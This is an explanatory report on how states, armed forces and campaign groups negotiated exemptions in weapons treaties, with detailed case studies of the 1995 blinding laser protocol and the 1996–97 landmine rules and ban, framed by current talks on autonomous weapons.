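# How armed forces, foreign ministries and disarmament groups have shaped weapons rules together, and what this means for rules on AI

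## Who writes weapons rules and how exemptions enter them

Weapons rules are the limits that states accept on the arms they build, hold, sell or use in war. Between 1995 and 2008, states adopted treaties on blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions (containers that scatter many small bombs, called submunitions). They have also endorsed declarations on explosive weapons in towns and on military AI. They are still arguing about autonomous weapons, which identify, select and engage targets without a human operator carrying out those steps. Campaign groups, the Red Cross, defence scientists and serving officers contributed to much of this work alongside diplomats.

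A partnership is any arrangement in which officials or soldiers work with campaign groups to produce evidence, wording or monitoring for a weapons rule. "Co-governing" is a loose word for this, because only states vote on and adopt the rule, and a state that dislikes the result can usually stay out. Campaigners can still influence the wording, especially the exemptions, which leave a weapon, a user or a situation outside the rule.

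### The actors and what they want

Foreign ministries run the negotiations. Their main forum is the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. The CCW's *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) requires a delegate's credentials to come from the head of state or government or from the foreign minister. A foreign ministry generally wants an agreement its allies can tolerate and other ministries at home will not block.

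Those other ministries include defence, which wants to keep weapons it expects to need and to go on fighting beside allies who have accepted different rules. Serving officers sometimes disagree with the ministry, because a weapon that endangers civilians can also endanger troops who have to cross the same ground later. Defence research institutes, such as Norway's, test munitions and measure such things as the failure rate, which is the share that do not explode as intended and remain on the ground as duds. Their figures are influential because soldiers trust them, though the institutes usually depend on the defence budget.

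States gave the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) legal tasks in the Geneva Conventions, such as visiting prisoners of war, so it has higher standing in negotiations than an ordinary campaign group. Under the 2006 CCW rules, its representatives may join deliberations as observers, including those of subsidiary bodies, so that the conference can draw on their expertise. Non-governmental organisations may attend public meetings and submit written contributions, but they may speak in plenary only if the presiding officer invites them and the meeting approves. The ICRC still takes positions, and the ICRC (2026) has called on states to urgently adopt binding prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons.

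Campaign coalitions, such as the Cluster Munition Coalition and Stop Killer Robots, bring together many organisations behind one demand, usually a ban with few exemptions. Companies also have interests in the rules, and some forums admit them. Under the rules for Arms Trade Treaty conferences, industry associations may attend as observers on the same footing as international coalitions of campaign groups.

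### Five degrees of partnership

Consultation is the weakest form of partnership. On 28 January 2026 the chair of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW body that has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017, held an online meeting for observers. The chair introduced the latest changes to the draft text, according to Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026). Observers at such a meeting see the wording early, but the chair can ignore their comments.

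Access to the negotiating room is valuable to campaigners because they can hear which delegation objects to which phrase. The Dublin Diplomatic Conference on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Rules of Procedure* (2008) listed the Cluster Munition Coalition by name among the observers, alongside the ICRC and the UN Secretary-General. In the CCW, states have disagreed about this access. *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* (Varella and Acheson, 2023) reports that Russia argued in 2023 that observers should speak only in informal sessions. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group with a stake in the dispute, reports in *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia’s objections to civil society* (2024) that the whole annual meeting ran informally a year later because Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only with limits on observers.

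Partners can also produce evidence together. A demining charity might count duds in a field after a war while a defence laboratory fires the same munition on a test range, and the two might publish their figures side by side. This would give the charity technical credibility and the laboratory data it could not get from range tests.

Drafting together is rarer because campaigners at the CCW depend on states to get their wording into the official record. The CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025) lists nineteen numbered working papers. Eighteen came from states or groups of states, one of them led by the European Union, and one came from the ICRC. Campaign groups attended the meeting but submitted none. A campaigner who wants a phrase in the record therefore needs a friendly state to table it, or a place on a state's delegation, which is possible because the 2006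 rules let each state choose its own advisers.

Joint monitoring begins once a rule exists. For mines and cluster munitions, campaign researchers publish regular reports on what each country has done, and diplomats use them. Monitoring does not depend on the earlier degrees of cooperation, so a group that had no part in drafting a rule can still count stockpiles.

### Where states and companies can write a rule

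The CCW is the obvious place for rules on new weapons, because its members designed it to take them on. Any member may propose an additional protocol at any time, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. But all the members must agree to adopt it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance*. A state joining the convention must accept at least two of the five current protocols and can decline the others.

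The CCW's members take decisions by consensus. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) distinguishes this from unanimity, because consensus requires only that no state formally objects, and a state may join it while disliking parts of the text. The practice keeps the large military powers involved in negotiations, but it also gives each of them something close to a veto, so a state can ask for an exemption in return for not objecting. In November 2026 the CCW's 128 parties failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons because the United States, Russia and other military powers opposed it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

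States that lose patience can write a stand-alone treaty under rules that permit voting, so that no single state has a veto. The Dublin conference was to seek general agreement but, if that failed, could decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of states present and voting. Each state had one vote, and abstentions did not count. Only states that had subscribed to an earlier declaration in favour of a treaty could participate fully; others could attend as observers. However, the states most attached to the weapon may never join such a treaty.

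States can combine consensus and voting. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, so its supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Ebo and Prizeman note that states often return to consensus when they implement a treaty they adopted by vote.

A political declaration is a text in which states make public promises that are not legally binding. No parliament has to ratify it, so states can adopt it quickly. A national directive is an instruction from a defence ministry to its own forces and buyers, such as the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. It can be detailed and can have real force inside the chain of command, but the ministry can rewrite it. A contract binds only one government and one supplier, and outsiders often cannot read it. AI companies have nonetheless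 tried to put limits on military use into contracts with the Pentagon, where no treaty set such limits.

### The law already in place

New weapons rules build on international humanitarian law (IHL). The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* describes IHL as the rules that protect people who are not, or are no longer, fighting, and that regulate how the parties to a conflict fight. Three of its principles come up constantly in weapons talks. Distinction requires attackers to aim at military targets and not at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions in attack are practical steps that reduce harm to civilians, such as checking a target or choosing another moment.

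IHL also includes a duty to examine weapons before using them. Under Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The great majority of states are party to the protocol, and the ICRC's *Legal Review of New Weapons* notes that some states outside it also review their weapons. The duty is weaker in practice, because each state reviews its own weapons and the article does not oblige it to publish the result. In *Review of new weapons*, an undated page written after 2006, the ICRC says it knows of formal review procedures in only a few countries.

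Much of the argument over new rules is about whether the general principles of international humanitarian law are enough. At the November 2026 conference, Russia contended that existing law already governs autonomous weapons, while most governments held that it was not designed for automated targeting decisions. General principles apply to every weapon, including those not yet invented, and need no list of exemptions. However, each state applies them to itself, case by case and often in secret. A specific rule fixes the answer in advance, which requires negotiators to decide exactly what it covers.

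A weapon exempt from a specific rule is still subject to the general law. Under Article 2 of the CCW, the convention and its protocols may not be read as reducing any other obligation under IHL. An exemption removes the automatic ban, but a commander must still apply distinction, proportionality and precautions to each attack.

### Six routes for an exemption

An imaginary treaty banning weapons that deafen people makes the routes easier to see.

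| Route | Invented clause | What escapes the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The ban covers devices "specifically designed" to cause permanent deafness | A crowd-control loudhailer that also deafens people |
| Exclusion list | The ban does not cover sirens, ships' horns or bird-scarers | A bird-scarer that a unit bolts to a lorry and points at a trench |
| Numerical threshold | The ban covers devices louder than 150 decibels at one metre | A new model rated at 149 |
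| Retention clause | A state may keep the minimum number necessary for training | A store of 4,000 devices, if the state considers 4,000 the minimum |
| Delay | States must destroy their stocks within eight years and may request more time | Devices still in a depot in year twelve |
| Joint-operations clause | Forces may operate alongside allies that have not accepted the treaty | A tanker crew that refuels an ally's aircraft carrying the device |

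The loudhailer falls outside the rule because weapons are defined by what their makers intended them to do rather than by what they do in use. Enforcement therefore depends on proving intent, and most of the evidence is in the manufacturer's files. A decibel threshold looks more objective, but it moves the dispute to measurement, because a device that measures 150 decibels on an open test range can give a different reading in an alley.

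Definitions, exclusion lists and thresholds determine which objects a treaty covers, and they usually appear together near the beginning. Retention clauses, delays and joint-operations clauses keep an object banned but make exceptions for particular holders, periods or situations. These clauses are often in separate articles, so a reader who checks only the definition can miss these exemptions.

Not every exemption is a concession to the armed forces. Without its exclusion list, the imaginary treaty might ban fire engines. Whether an exemption is sensible or a loophole depends on what it allows in practice, so evidence about use in the field is very important in these negotiations.

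States can also exempt themselves without changing the text. Ebo and Prizeman describe how states increasingly join consensus while "dissociating" from parts of the outcome. In July 2025 the United States dissociated itself from four provisions of a UN working group's report on information security. Anyone counting exemptions in a declaration therefore also has to read the statements that accompany it.

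### Tracing who put the words there

If negotiators keep their drafts, researchers can look for influence on the wording by comparing the dated versions, noting each change, and searching for an earlier proposal that contains the same words. Suppose the March draft of an imaginary treaty covers devices "designed" to deafen, the June draft says "specifically designed", and a working paper that one government tabled in April contains the extra word. That government's country makes loudhailers, which the narrower wording could exempt. This is good evidence that the government influenced the text, but not proof. Several other delegations may have asked for the same change privately, or the chair may have copied the phrase from an older treaty.

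Procedural rules make it easier to trace how exemptions enter weapons rules. Both the CCW rules of 2006 and the Dublin rules ask delegations to submit proposals in writing, normally for circulation no later than the day before discussion. The Dublin rules also made a draft of 21 January 2008 the basic proposal, so comparing it with the adopted convention shows what the conference itself changed. Working groups leave a gap in the record because they generally meet in private in both settings. Ebo and Prizeman point out that under consensus, states can also hide behind the one delegation that objects, in which case the record shows only one of several opponents.

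Participants' accounts of their influence are weaker evidence than drafts. Campaign groups have to satisfy donors, diplomats have to credit ministers, and people tend to remember events in their own favour even when they do not mean to mislead. According to Reaching Critical Will, Austria told a CCW meeting that the ICRC and non-governmental organisations had been instrumental in creating the convention and its protocols. That may well be right, but Austria was arguing at the time that observers should keep their right to take part, and Reaching Critical Will is itself a campaign group.

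In *Understanding international efforts to address the humanitarian impacts of cluster munitions, 2003-08*, Borrie (2012) checked official and unpublished documents against nearly ninety interviews and the author's own notes from the meetings. Borrie concluded that evidence-gathering by non-state groups was central to starting the talks that produced the cluster munition ban, and that the negotiations also exposed the limits of campaigners' influence. Borrie had to be more tentative about the motives of the United States, which stayed away from the talks. WikiLeaks then released thousands of American diplomatic cables, including a few dozen relevant ones in which officials described their aims to one another without expecting the public to read them.

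## Blinding laser weapons, 1986 to 1995

Armies have used lasers to measure the distance to a target since the mid-1960s, and later to guide bombs and missiles. The same light can destroy eyesight, because the eye focuses a visible or near-infrared beam onto a tiny spot on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, making it about 100,000 times more intense. No treatment repairs the damage. By the 1980s several countries were working on lasers that could disable an enemy's sights and sensors, and often the eyes of the people using them. In October 1995 the CCW's members adopted the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), known as Protocol IV, which banned some of these weapons before any army had fielded them in significant numbers.

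### Showing that the weapons were real

At the International Conference of the Red Cross in 1986, Sweden and Switzerland proposed a resolution suggesting that blinding soldiers with lasers might already be illegal, because the law of war forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Doswald-Beck (1996), an ICRC lawyer who took part in the later negotiations, writes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that a few states with an interest in the weapons opposed the idea and most of the others thought it was science fiction. The conference settled for an appeal to governments to take care when developing new weapons. Sweden met the same indifference at the UN General Assembly that year and the next.

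The ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988) reproduces the opposing case, which Army lawyer W. Hays Parks prepared in September 1988. Parks argued that soldiers may lawfully kill, and that no rule limits them to wounds that heal by the end of the war. He considered a laser injury more humane than one from shell fragments, which also blind people and often kill them. He also thought a ban would make the law contradict itself, because a laser aimed at a tank could lawfully blind the soldiers riding on it, but aiming one at a soldier walking ten metres away would be illegal.

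Doswald-Beck later drew an analogy with civilians, whom attackers may not target but may harm incidentally while attacking something else. The analogy does not quite answer Parks, because his point was about enemy soldiers, whom attackers may target. A ban on deliberate blinding therefore needed a reason specific to blindness.

The ICRC held four expert meetings on blinding laser weapons between June 1989 and April 1991. At the first, weapons specialists, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers discussed whether anyone was likely to make such weapons in significant numbers, whether they would usually blind, and whether the law already covered them. In May and June 1990 a smaller group studied the technology and the injuries. In November 1990 doctors, surgeons and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war wounds, because states opposed to any rule were arguing that being blinded was better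 than being killed. In April 1991, 37 officials from 22 countries, attending in a personal capacity, discussed law and policy with some of the scientists. They disagreed about whether blinding by laser was already illegal, but a large majority wanted a specific treaty rule and suggested a new CCW protocol.

*Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters 1996) reports some of the experts' findings. About half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days, but blinded soldiers never do. The energy that destroys a sensor is close to the energy that damages an eye, so a clause separating "anti-sensor" lasers from "anti-eye" lasers would have little basis in physics. The ICRC was not neutral, since it convened the experts and chose the questions, but it invited officials from governments that might disagree and sent the full reports to every state in 1993.

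In 1993 France requested a conference to review the CCW, which gave the ICRC a chance to propose rules on lasers. The conference was about landmines, and its agenda left room for new protocols only because Sweden kept pressing for it. In August 1994 Sweden and the ICRC each submitted a text on lasers. Twelve of the thirteen countries that spoke approved of a ban on using lasers to blind, although many insisted on wording that would still allow range-finders and target designators.

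The ICRC then took the issue to the public. It published an eight-page brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, and it won the support of groups including the World Medical Association, the World Blind Union and the Blinded Veterans Association. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol, and the chairman of the preparatory talks circulated a draft. Only the United States opposed any protocol.

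### The American reversal

In the spring of 1995 the Chinese company Norinco exhibited a tripod-mounted "laser disturber", the ZM-87, at an arms fair in South-East Asia. The sales leaflet advertised the weapon's ability to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. Meanwhile the US Army was preparing to buy the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), a laser mounted on an M16 rifle. Doswald-Beck thought the two weapons helped the campaign, because ministries could no longer treat the problem as distant.

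Human Rights Watch's *U.S. Blinding Laser Weapons* (May 1995) described ten American programmes, including the LCMS. Two months earlier, assistant defense secretary H. Allen Holmes had told members of Congress that the Pentagon had only two. Two of the ten had supposedly been cancelled, and the researchers did not know what had become of two more. The group had also used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the Army's 1994 legal review of the LCMS, which showed that the beam could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet, or about 900 metres.

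Senator Patrick Leahy and Representatives Lane Evans and Ronald Dellums had already asked the administration to support a ban. President Clinton replied in February that talks on lasers would distract from landmines. Peters found this unconvincing, since the three legislators were among the leading campaigners against mines. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary William Perry asking for a policy against deliberately blinding people with lasers.

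*Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) describes an intense and often emotional argument inside the Pentagon that summer. Some of the resistance came from officers. When the Marines took experimental lasers to Somalia in January 1995, the commander there, Lieutenant General Anthony Zinni, forbade troops to dazzle or flash-blind anyone with them. Perry found little enthusiasm among senior officers for blinding as a tactic. Jan Lodal, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that it made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

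On 1 September, with the agreement of General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the department announced that it prohibited lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently and would support negotiations on a ban. The Army had signed a production contract for the LCMS the day before. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) puts the contract at $16.8 million for 50 weapons and 25 training units, whereas Arkin gives $12 million for 20. Human Rights Watch suspected that officials had worded the new policy to protect the LCMS, but the Pentagon ordered an end to the programme on 5 October.

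Doswald-Beck credits the Human Rights Watch report, the press coverage and the ICRC's contacts with prompting the Pentagon's review. As an ICRC official, Doswald-Beck had some stake in that account, but the order of events fits it. Lodal's remark suggests that the review ended as it did because the armed forces lost little by giving up the weapon. The Marine Corps also worried that enemy lasers would blind its own troops, which made a ban more attractive. The campaign forced a decision, but it might well have failed against a weapon that senior officers valued.

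### Five drafts side by side

The five main texts show the ban shifting from an act, blinding people, to an object, a weapon designed to blind.

| Text | What it forbids | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, August 1994 | Using laser beams against people where serious eye damage is "the intention or expected result" | Eye damage that the user neither intends nor expects |
| ICRC, August 1994 | "Blinding as a method of warfare", by any means, and the use of laser weapons against eyesight | Accidental blinding, by implication |
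| Chairman's draft, January 1995 | Using beams "of a nature to cause permanent blindness" against eyesight as a method of warfare; using lasers "primarily designed to blind" | Incidental blinding from legitimate battlefield use |
| Pentagon policy, September 1995 | Using lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" | Lasers designed for another purpose; eyes behind magnifying optics |
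| Protocol IV, October 1995 | Using or transferring laser weapons so designed, even if blinding is only "one of their combat functions" | Incidental blinding, including by lasers aimed at optical equipment; production |

The ICRC's text first lost support at an informal meeting in January 1995, where several governments said that they could ban blinding by laser but were uncomfortable banning blinding weapons in general without naming the type. The chairman's draft kept the phrase "method of warfare", which would have made deliberate blinding unlawful whatever the laser's original purpose. In Vienna that autumn the United States, which had already had difficulty with the phrase in the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, called it ambiguous. Most states would have accepted it, but the adopted protocol omits it.

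### What each clause covers

Article 1 of the protocol covers laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so the ban depends on what a weapon was made to do. The wording came from the Pentagon's policy, and delegations disagreed about what "specifically" meant. The Americans said it would cover a weapon with several functions if one of them was to blind. The French delegation took it to mean "exclusively", and the British preferred "primarily". The ICRC objected to a ban that depended on an ambiguous word and urged delegates to write the American interpretation into the text. They did so by adding "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". A manufacturer therefore cannot escape the ban just by giving a blinding weapon another use.

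The clause still does not cover a weapon that blinds people if nobody designed it to. The obvious example is a range-finder, which nearly every delegation wanted to protect. It is harder to say how Article 1 treats the LCMS. The Army described it as a device for disrupting optical equipment, with an "ancillary" effect on people, whereas Norinco openly advertised that its ZM-87 could injure eyes. Human Rights Watch could see no clear difference between the two weapons' effects. But because Article 1 defines the banned weapons by their design, Norinco's leaflet would be strong evidence against the ZM-87, while the Army's fact sheet would help to defend the LCMS. Human Rights Watch had asked for a ban on lasers with blinding as a "primary effect", which would have made the makers' descriptions less important.

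"Unenhanced vision" means the naked eye or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses, but not one behind binoculars, a telescopic sight or a gunner's periscope. The American delegation said the phrase was meant to exclude systems for countering optics. But magnifying optics gather more of the beam and make the injury worse. Norinco claimed that the ZM-87 could injure the naked eye at two to three kilometres, and an eye behind a seven-power telescope at nearly five. The soldiers most likely to be looking towards an enemy laser, such as snipers, artillery observers and tank gunners, often use such instruments. When American officials protested about Soviet lasers in the 1980s, they did not distinguish between enhanced and unenhanced vision.

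Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling loss of sight. It equates serious disability with visual acuity below 20/200 on the Snellen chart, the letter chart opticians use. A person at 20/200 sees at 20 feet what someone with normal sight sees at 200. The United States had proposed 20/400, which would have excluded people whose sight fell between the two figures.

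The acuity figure is a poor measure of laser injuries. John Marshall, a specialist whom the ICRC brought to Vienna, explained to delegates that the acuity scale measures blur and reflects medical work on cataracts, while a laser destroys patches of the retina. He recommended a purely functional description, but some delegations insisted on a figure so that they could tell whether someone had broken the rule, and one said that its weapons designers needed it. Under the figure, someone who loses much of their side vision but can still read the chart may not count as blind. Under the article, vision is also measured with both eyes together. During the Gulf War, an American soldier looking through a laser range-finder saw a red flash and lost the sight of one eye. If the other eye was healthy, that soldier would fall outside the definition.

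### Who obtained the exemptions

An exemption for incidental blinding had wide support from the start. The chairman's draft of January 1995 already contained one, because many governments wanted to keep using laser range-finders and target designators. France and the United Kingdom thought the exemption was too weak and feared that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone would be accused of doing it deliberately. The British delegation said the United Kingdom would have to restrict its normal use of lasers, which would make other weapons less accurate. The United States also feared war crimes charges. Germany replied that governments should worry more about their soldiers being blinded than about their being prosecuted.

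Delegations then argued over whether the rule should bind individual soldiers or states. On 29 September Germany proposed a ban on ordering troops to blind people. China objected that this would not cover a soldier who did it without orders. Wolfgang Hoffmann, the German ambassador who chaired the committee negotiating the protocol, then borrowed language from Perry's policy statement about reducing injuries through training. After a Bulgarian-led working group produced another version, Sweden asked for one more informal round on the evening of 3 October. Article 2 as adopted requires states to take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness, including training. The phrase apparently came from the Dutch delegation. It gave most delegations a general duty that reached beyond purpose-built weapons, while placing that duty on governments, as the British and Americans wanted.

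The exemption for optics entered the text that same evening, when the words "including laser systems used against optical equipment" were added to Article 3. Until then, delegations had been content with the chairman's clause on incidental blinding. Doswald-Beck could not reconstruct the discussion, but believed that some delegations had agreed to Article 2 in return for the addition.

The record does not prove who asked for the exemption. Arkin attributes it to American insistence, which fits the American explanation of "unenhanced vision". But France had said in January that the rules must not hamper lasers that detect optical instruments, and its president told parliament in September that France needed lasers to neutralise sensors. Both governments had a motive, and both may have asked for it. Sweden, the ban's earliest sponsor, had called the meeting to strengthen Article 2.

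A proposal to ban production failed. Ten states supported it, but four argued that a ban would need intrusive inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them. Austria secured the ban on transfers by pointing out that a party to the protocol might otherwise sell the weapon to a state outside it. Delegates agreed that the protocol should apply in civil wars. They expected to copy the wording from the revised landmine rules, but the landmine talks ended in deadlock, so the text adopted on 13 October had no clause on scope.

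### Did the optics exemption empty the ban?

Campaigners in Vienna said that exempting lasers used against optical equipment was the same as not regulating blinding lasers at all. A laser aimed at binoculars leaves the glass undamaged, but the lenses concentrate the beam into the user's eye, so calling the target "equipment" is misleading. The term is more reasonable for a camera or an infrared sensor with a screen, where light has no path from the lens to the operator's eye. In November 1995 the European Parliament also complained of loopholes for weapons that target optical systems.

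Doswald-Beck and Peters both argue that the exemption is narrower than it looks, because Article 3 exempts only "incidental or collateral" blinding, and blinding someone by aiming at their binoculars is not incidental. Their reading of Article 3 is sound, but Article 1 still bans only weapons designed to blind unenhanced vision. A weapon designed solely to injure eyes behind telescopic sights would therefore fall outside the ban even without Article 3. The precautions in Article 2 also cover only unenhanced vision. Anyone charged with breaking the protocol by blinding a sniper through a scope would have a respectable defence, although the general rule against unnecessary suffering would still apply.

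The main defence of the text was that nothing stronger could have passed. Carnahan and Robertson (1996) note in *The Protocol On "Blinding Laser Weapons"* that a new protocol needed consensus. The few states most concerned presented the compromise on Articles 2 and 3 as the only one possible. Fifteen governments recorded their support for the protocol, and many said they would have liked it to be stricter. Hoffmann called the result "a step in the right direction".

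Nobody tested this claim by forcing the holdouts to block the text in public. It is credible about the phrase "method of warfare", because the United States had opposed any protocol until five weeks earlier and openly rejected the phrase. It is less convincing about the optics exemption, which was added late, in a private meeting, when the Pentagon was about to cancel the weapon it seemed to protect. Campaigners had little chance to find out whether the Americans would have given up the exemption.

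### What states did afterwards

The first dispute over interpretation began on 1 November 1995, when Parks, who had prepared the 1988 opinion, wrote in a new Army memorandum that the conference had not made it illegal to blind an individual enemy soldier. On this view states had outlawed only mass blinding. Leahy and Evans protested to Perry, who replied in May 1996 that both the protocol and Pentagon policy forbade using weapons specifically designed to blind against an individual soldier, and that the department did not intend to spend money developing weapons it could not use. A January 1997 policy extended the Pentagon's own ban to lasers designed to blind people who were using magnifying optics. This closed, for US forces only, a gap in the treaty that the US delegation had helped to write.

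*Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 Human Rights Watch paper, used the laser ban to argue for a ban on autonomous weapons. It claimed that no state, including those outside the protocol, had produced blinding lasers or used them in armed conflict. The argument depended on the laser ban having worked, and the claim needs some qualification. British warships carried a laser "dazzle sight" in the early 1980s, and at least five American weapons existed as prototypes by 1995. A silent beam also leaves little evidence, and the American soldier injured in the Gulf War may have been hit by either a weapon or an ordinary range-finder. Still, no army is known to have adopted a purpose-built blinding laser as standard equipment since 1995, and Norinco appears to have withdrawn its anti-personnel laser from the market.

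Armies turned instead to dazzlers, which overwhelm sight for seconds or minutes. Article 1 does not cover them because the blindness is temporary. Human Rights Watch's *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998) warned that some might be blinding weapons "in disguise". Marshall had argued in 1995 that any laser able to dazzle at its maximum range would blind people closer to it.

American forces in Iraq faced this problem at checkpoints, where drivers who failed to stop risked being shot. By 2006 Army lawyers had reviewed five green-light dazzlers, although the United States was not yet a party to Protocol IV. The Army calculated that a quarter-second exposure could injure an unaided eye only within about 8 to 18 metres, depending on the model, while the beam could disorient a driver at 200 metres in daylight. For someone using binoculars or similar optics, the danger zone extended to between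 56 and 120 metres. The lawyers recommended calculating a maximum exposure time for each device and briefing operators on it. Marshall was right about short range, but the Army could keep the dangerous range small compared with the useful one. Whether a dazzler blinds anyone depends largely on training and distance, and Article 2 covers both but sets no figure for either.

According to Chapple's *Magic Bullet?*, some militaries now deploy lasers against drones. Article 1 does not cover a laser built to bring down an aircraft, because it is not designed to blind. Its operators must still take the precautions in Article 2, which apply to every laser system, since a stray or reflected beam can reach a pilot or a bystander.

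## Anti-personnel mines, 1995 to 2026

An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive charge that goes off when a person steps on it, catches its tripwire or comes near it. It can stay dangerous for decades after a war ends. In the mid-1990s landmines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month, according to a US State Department estimate cited in the ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines* (1996). Clearing a $3 mine cost between $200 and $1,000.

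The CCW conference that adopted the laser protocol in October 1995 had met mainly to tighten the rules on mines, but it needed two more sessions to agree on a text. On 3 May 1996, it adopted a set of engineering standards for mines. Sixteen months later, a different group of states adopted a treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

### The 1996 engineering standards

The revised CCW text, *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), lets armies use anti-personnel mines that meet certain specifications. Plastic mines can contain so little metal that a detector misses them, so an anti-personnel mine must return a signal at least as strong as that from 8 grams of iron in a single lump.

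Another rule limits how long anti-personnel mines can last when an army scatters them by aircraft, rocket or artillery. No more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup, such as a battery that runs flat, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. Of 5,000 mines, up to 500 can therefore remain intact after 30 days, and up to five can still work after 120.

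The protocol contains several exemptions. Hand-laid mines need not self-destruct if soldiers mark, fence and watch the minefield, and this duty ends if an enemy attack forces the army off the ground. Mines that throw fragments in one direction, such as the American Claymore, can stand unfenced for up to 72 hours if the unit that placed them stays close and keeps civilians out. Governments could also delay applying both specifications to their older mines until nine years after the protocol came into force.

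The definition contained another loophole because it covers only mines "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person. The ICRC feared that governments would claim some other primary purpose for mines that were plainly anti-personnel. The wording suited the delegations. According to the ICRC study, governments argued that the protocol should allow the weapons they already had, or be changed to allow them.

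Goldblat, in *Land-mines and blinding laser weapons*, judged that changes to the construction of mines could not greatly reduce casualties. The officers who endorsed the ICRC study agreed. They pointed out that armies may scatter mines repeatedly in a long war, that self-destruct devices may be unreliable, and that people stay off land where they can see mines. The last point is the most damaging, because a farmer who finds 500 intact mines has to treat them all as live, even if only five are. But the protocol had two strengths. It applied in civil wars, which the laser protocol did not, and it belonged to a forum that included Russia, China, India and Pakistan.

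### Canada leaves the consensus forum

By the time the CCW conference closed, more than 40 states wanted a total ban. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998), written by two members of the ICRC's delegation to the final negotiations, describes what followed. Canada invited the states that favoured a ban to Ottawa in October 1996, and fifty came as full participants. Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister, surprised the governments present by ending the meeting with a request that every government return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. The president of the ICRC and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition that six groups had started in 1992, supported the request at once.

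Casey-Maslen explains that Axworthy and his staff thought the CCW's tradition of consensus would block any ban. They therefore worked outside the CCW with a core group of governments that shared the work. Austria wrote the drafts, Germany and Belgium hosted meetings, and Norway convened the final conference in Oslo in September 1997, chaired by Jakob Selebi of South Africa. The rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. Only states that had endorsed a declaration supporting a ban could vote, and 97 had signed it in Brussels that June.

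Velin (1997) reports in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* that the conference never voted. The chairman could judge what most delegations favoured and move on, and a delegation that objected knew it could lose. About a third of the 90 full participants were African states, including badly mined countries such as Angola and Mozambique. They opposed exceptions together, which was enough to deny any such proposal a two-thirds majority.

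The ICBL and the ICRC attended the Oslo negotiations as observers. Some campaigners had more access because at least four delegations, those of Australia, Austria, Canada and the Netherlands, included someone from a non-governmental organisation, a practice Australia had begun at the CCW talks in 1995. Some of these people negotiated for their governments on the article about helping mined countries. That article contains the campaign's most traceable contribution, a duty to help survivors back into social and economic life, which the ICBL proposed. The ICBL objected strenuously over the number of mines that states could keep for training, but lost.

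Maslen and Herby thought the ICBL and the ICRC were useful in different ways. The ICBL could criticise particular governments in public, which the ICRC could not easily do. The ICRC's network of professional officers gave it access to armies, which campaigners lacked.

### The officers' evidence

In January 1994 the ICRC asked a group of military experts whether armies needed anti-personnel mines. They unanimously agreed that the mine was a legitimate weapon with no viable alternative, and they blamed the casualties on irregular forces. The ICRC still came out in favour of a ban the following month, and then commissioned a study to test the experts' claims.

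Brigadier Patrick Blagden, a retired British combat engineer who had advised the UN on demining, wrote the study's main text. He looked at 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which anti-personnel mines had a major effect on the outcome. Armies had rarely marked and mapped their minefields as their own doctrine required. Border minefields were dangerous and expensive to maintain, and they had not stopped infiltrators. Infantry had sometimes walked through minefields and accepted the losses. The study did find that the mines had marginal tactical value under conditions that are hard to meet, such as a short war between disciplined armies on fairly static fronts, with time and money to clear up afterwards.

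It also described alternatives. On one border, South African forces had mounted directional charges on six-metre poles and linked them to sensors. A soldier in an armoured post confirmed each alarm before any charge fired, and the crews could switch the system off to let farmers and cattle through.

Eight officers from eight countries met in Geneva in February 1996 and unanimously endorsed the conclusions of a study ordered by the ICRC. By August 1997, 55 active and retired officers from 19 countries had endorsed them. Twelve were from Peru and seven from Slovenia, and none were American, Russian or Chinese, so support was narrower than it appears from the totals. The ICRC had already made up its mind when it ordered the study, and its legal staff helped to edit it.

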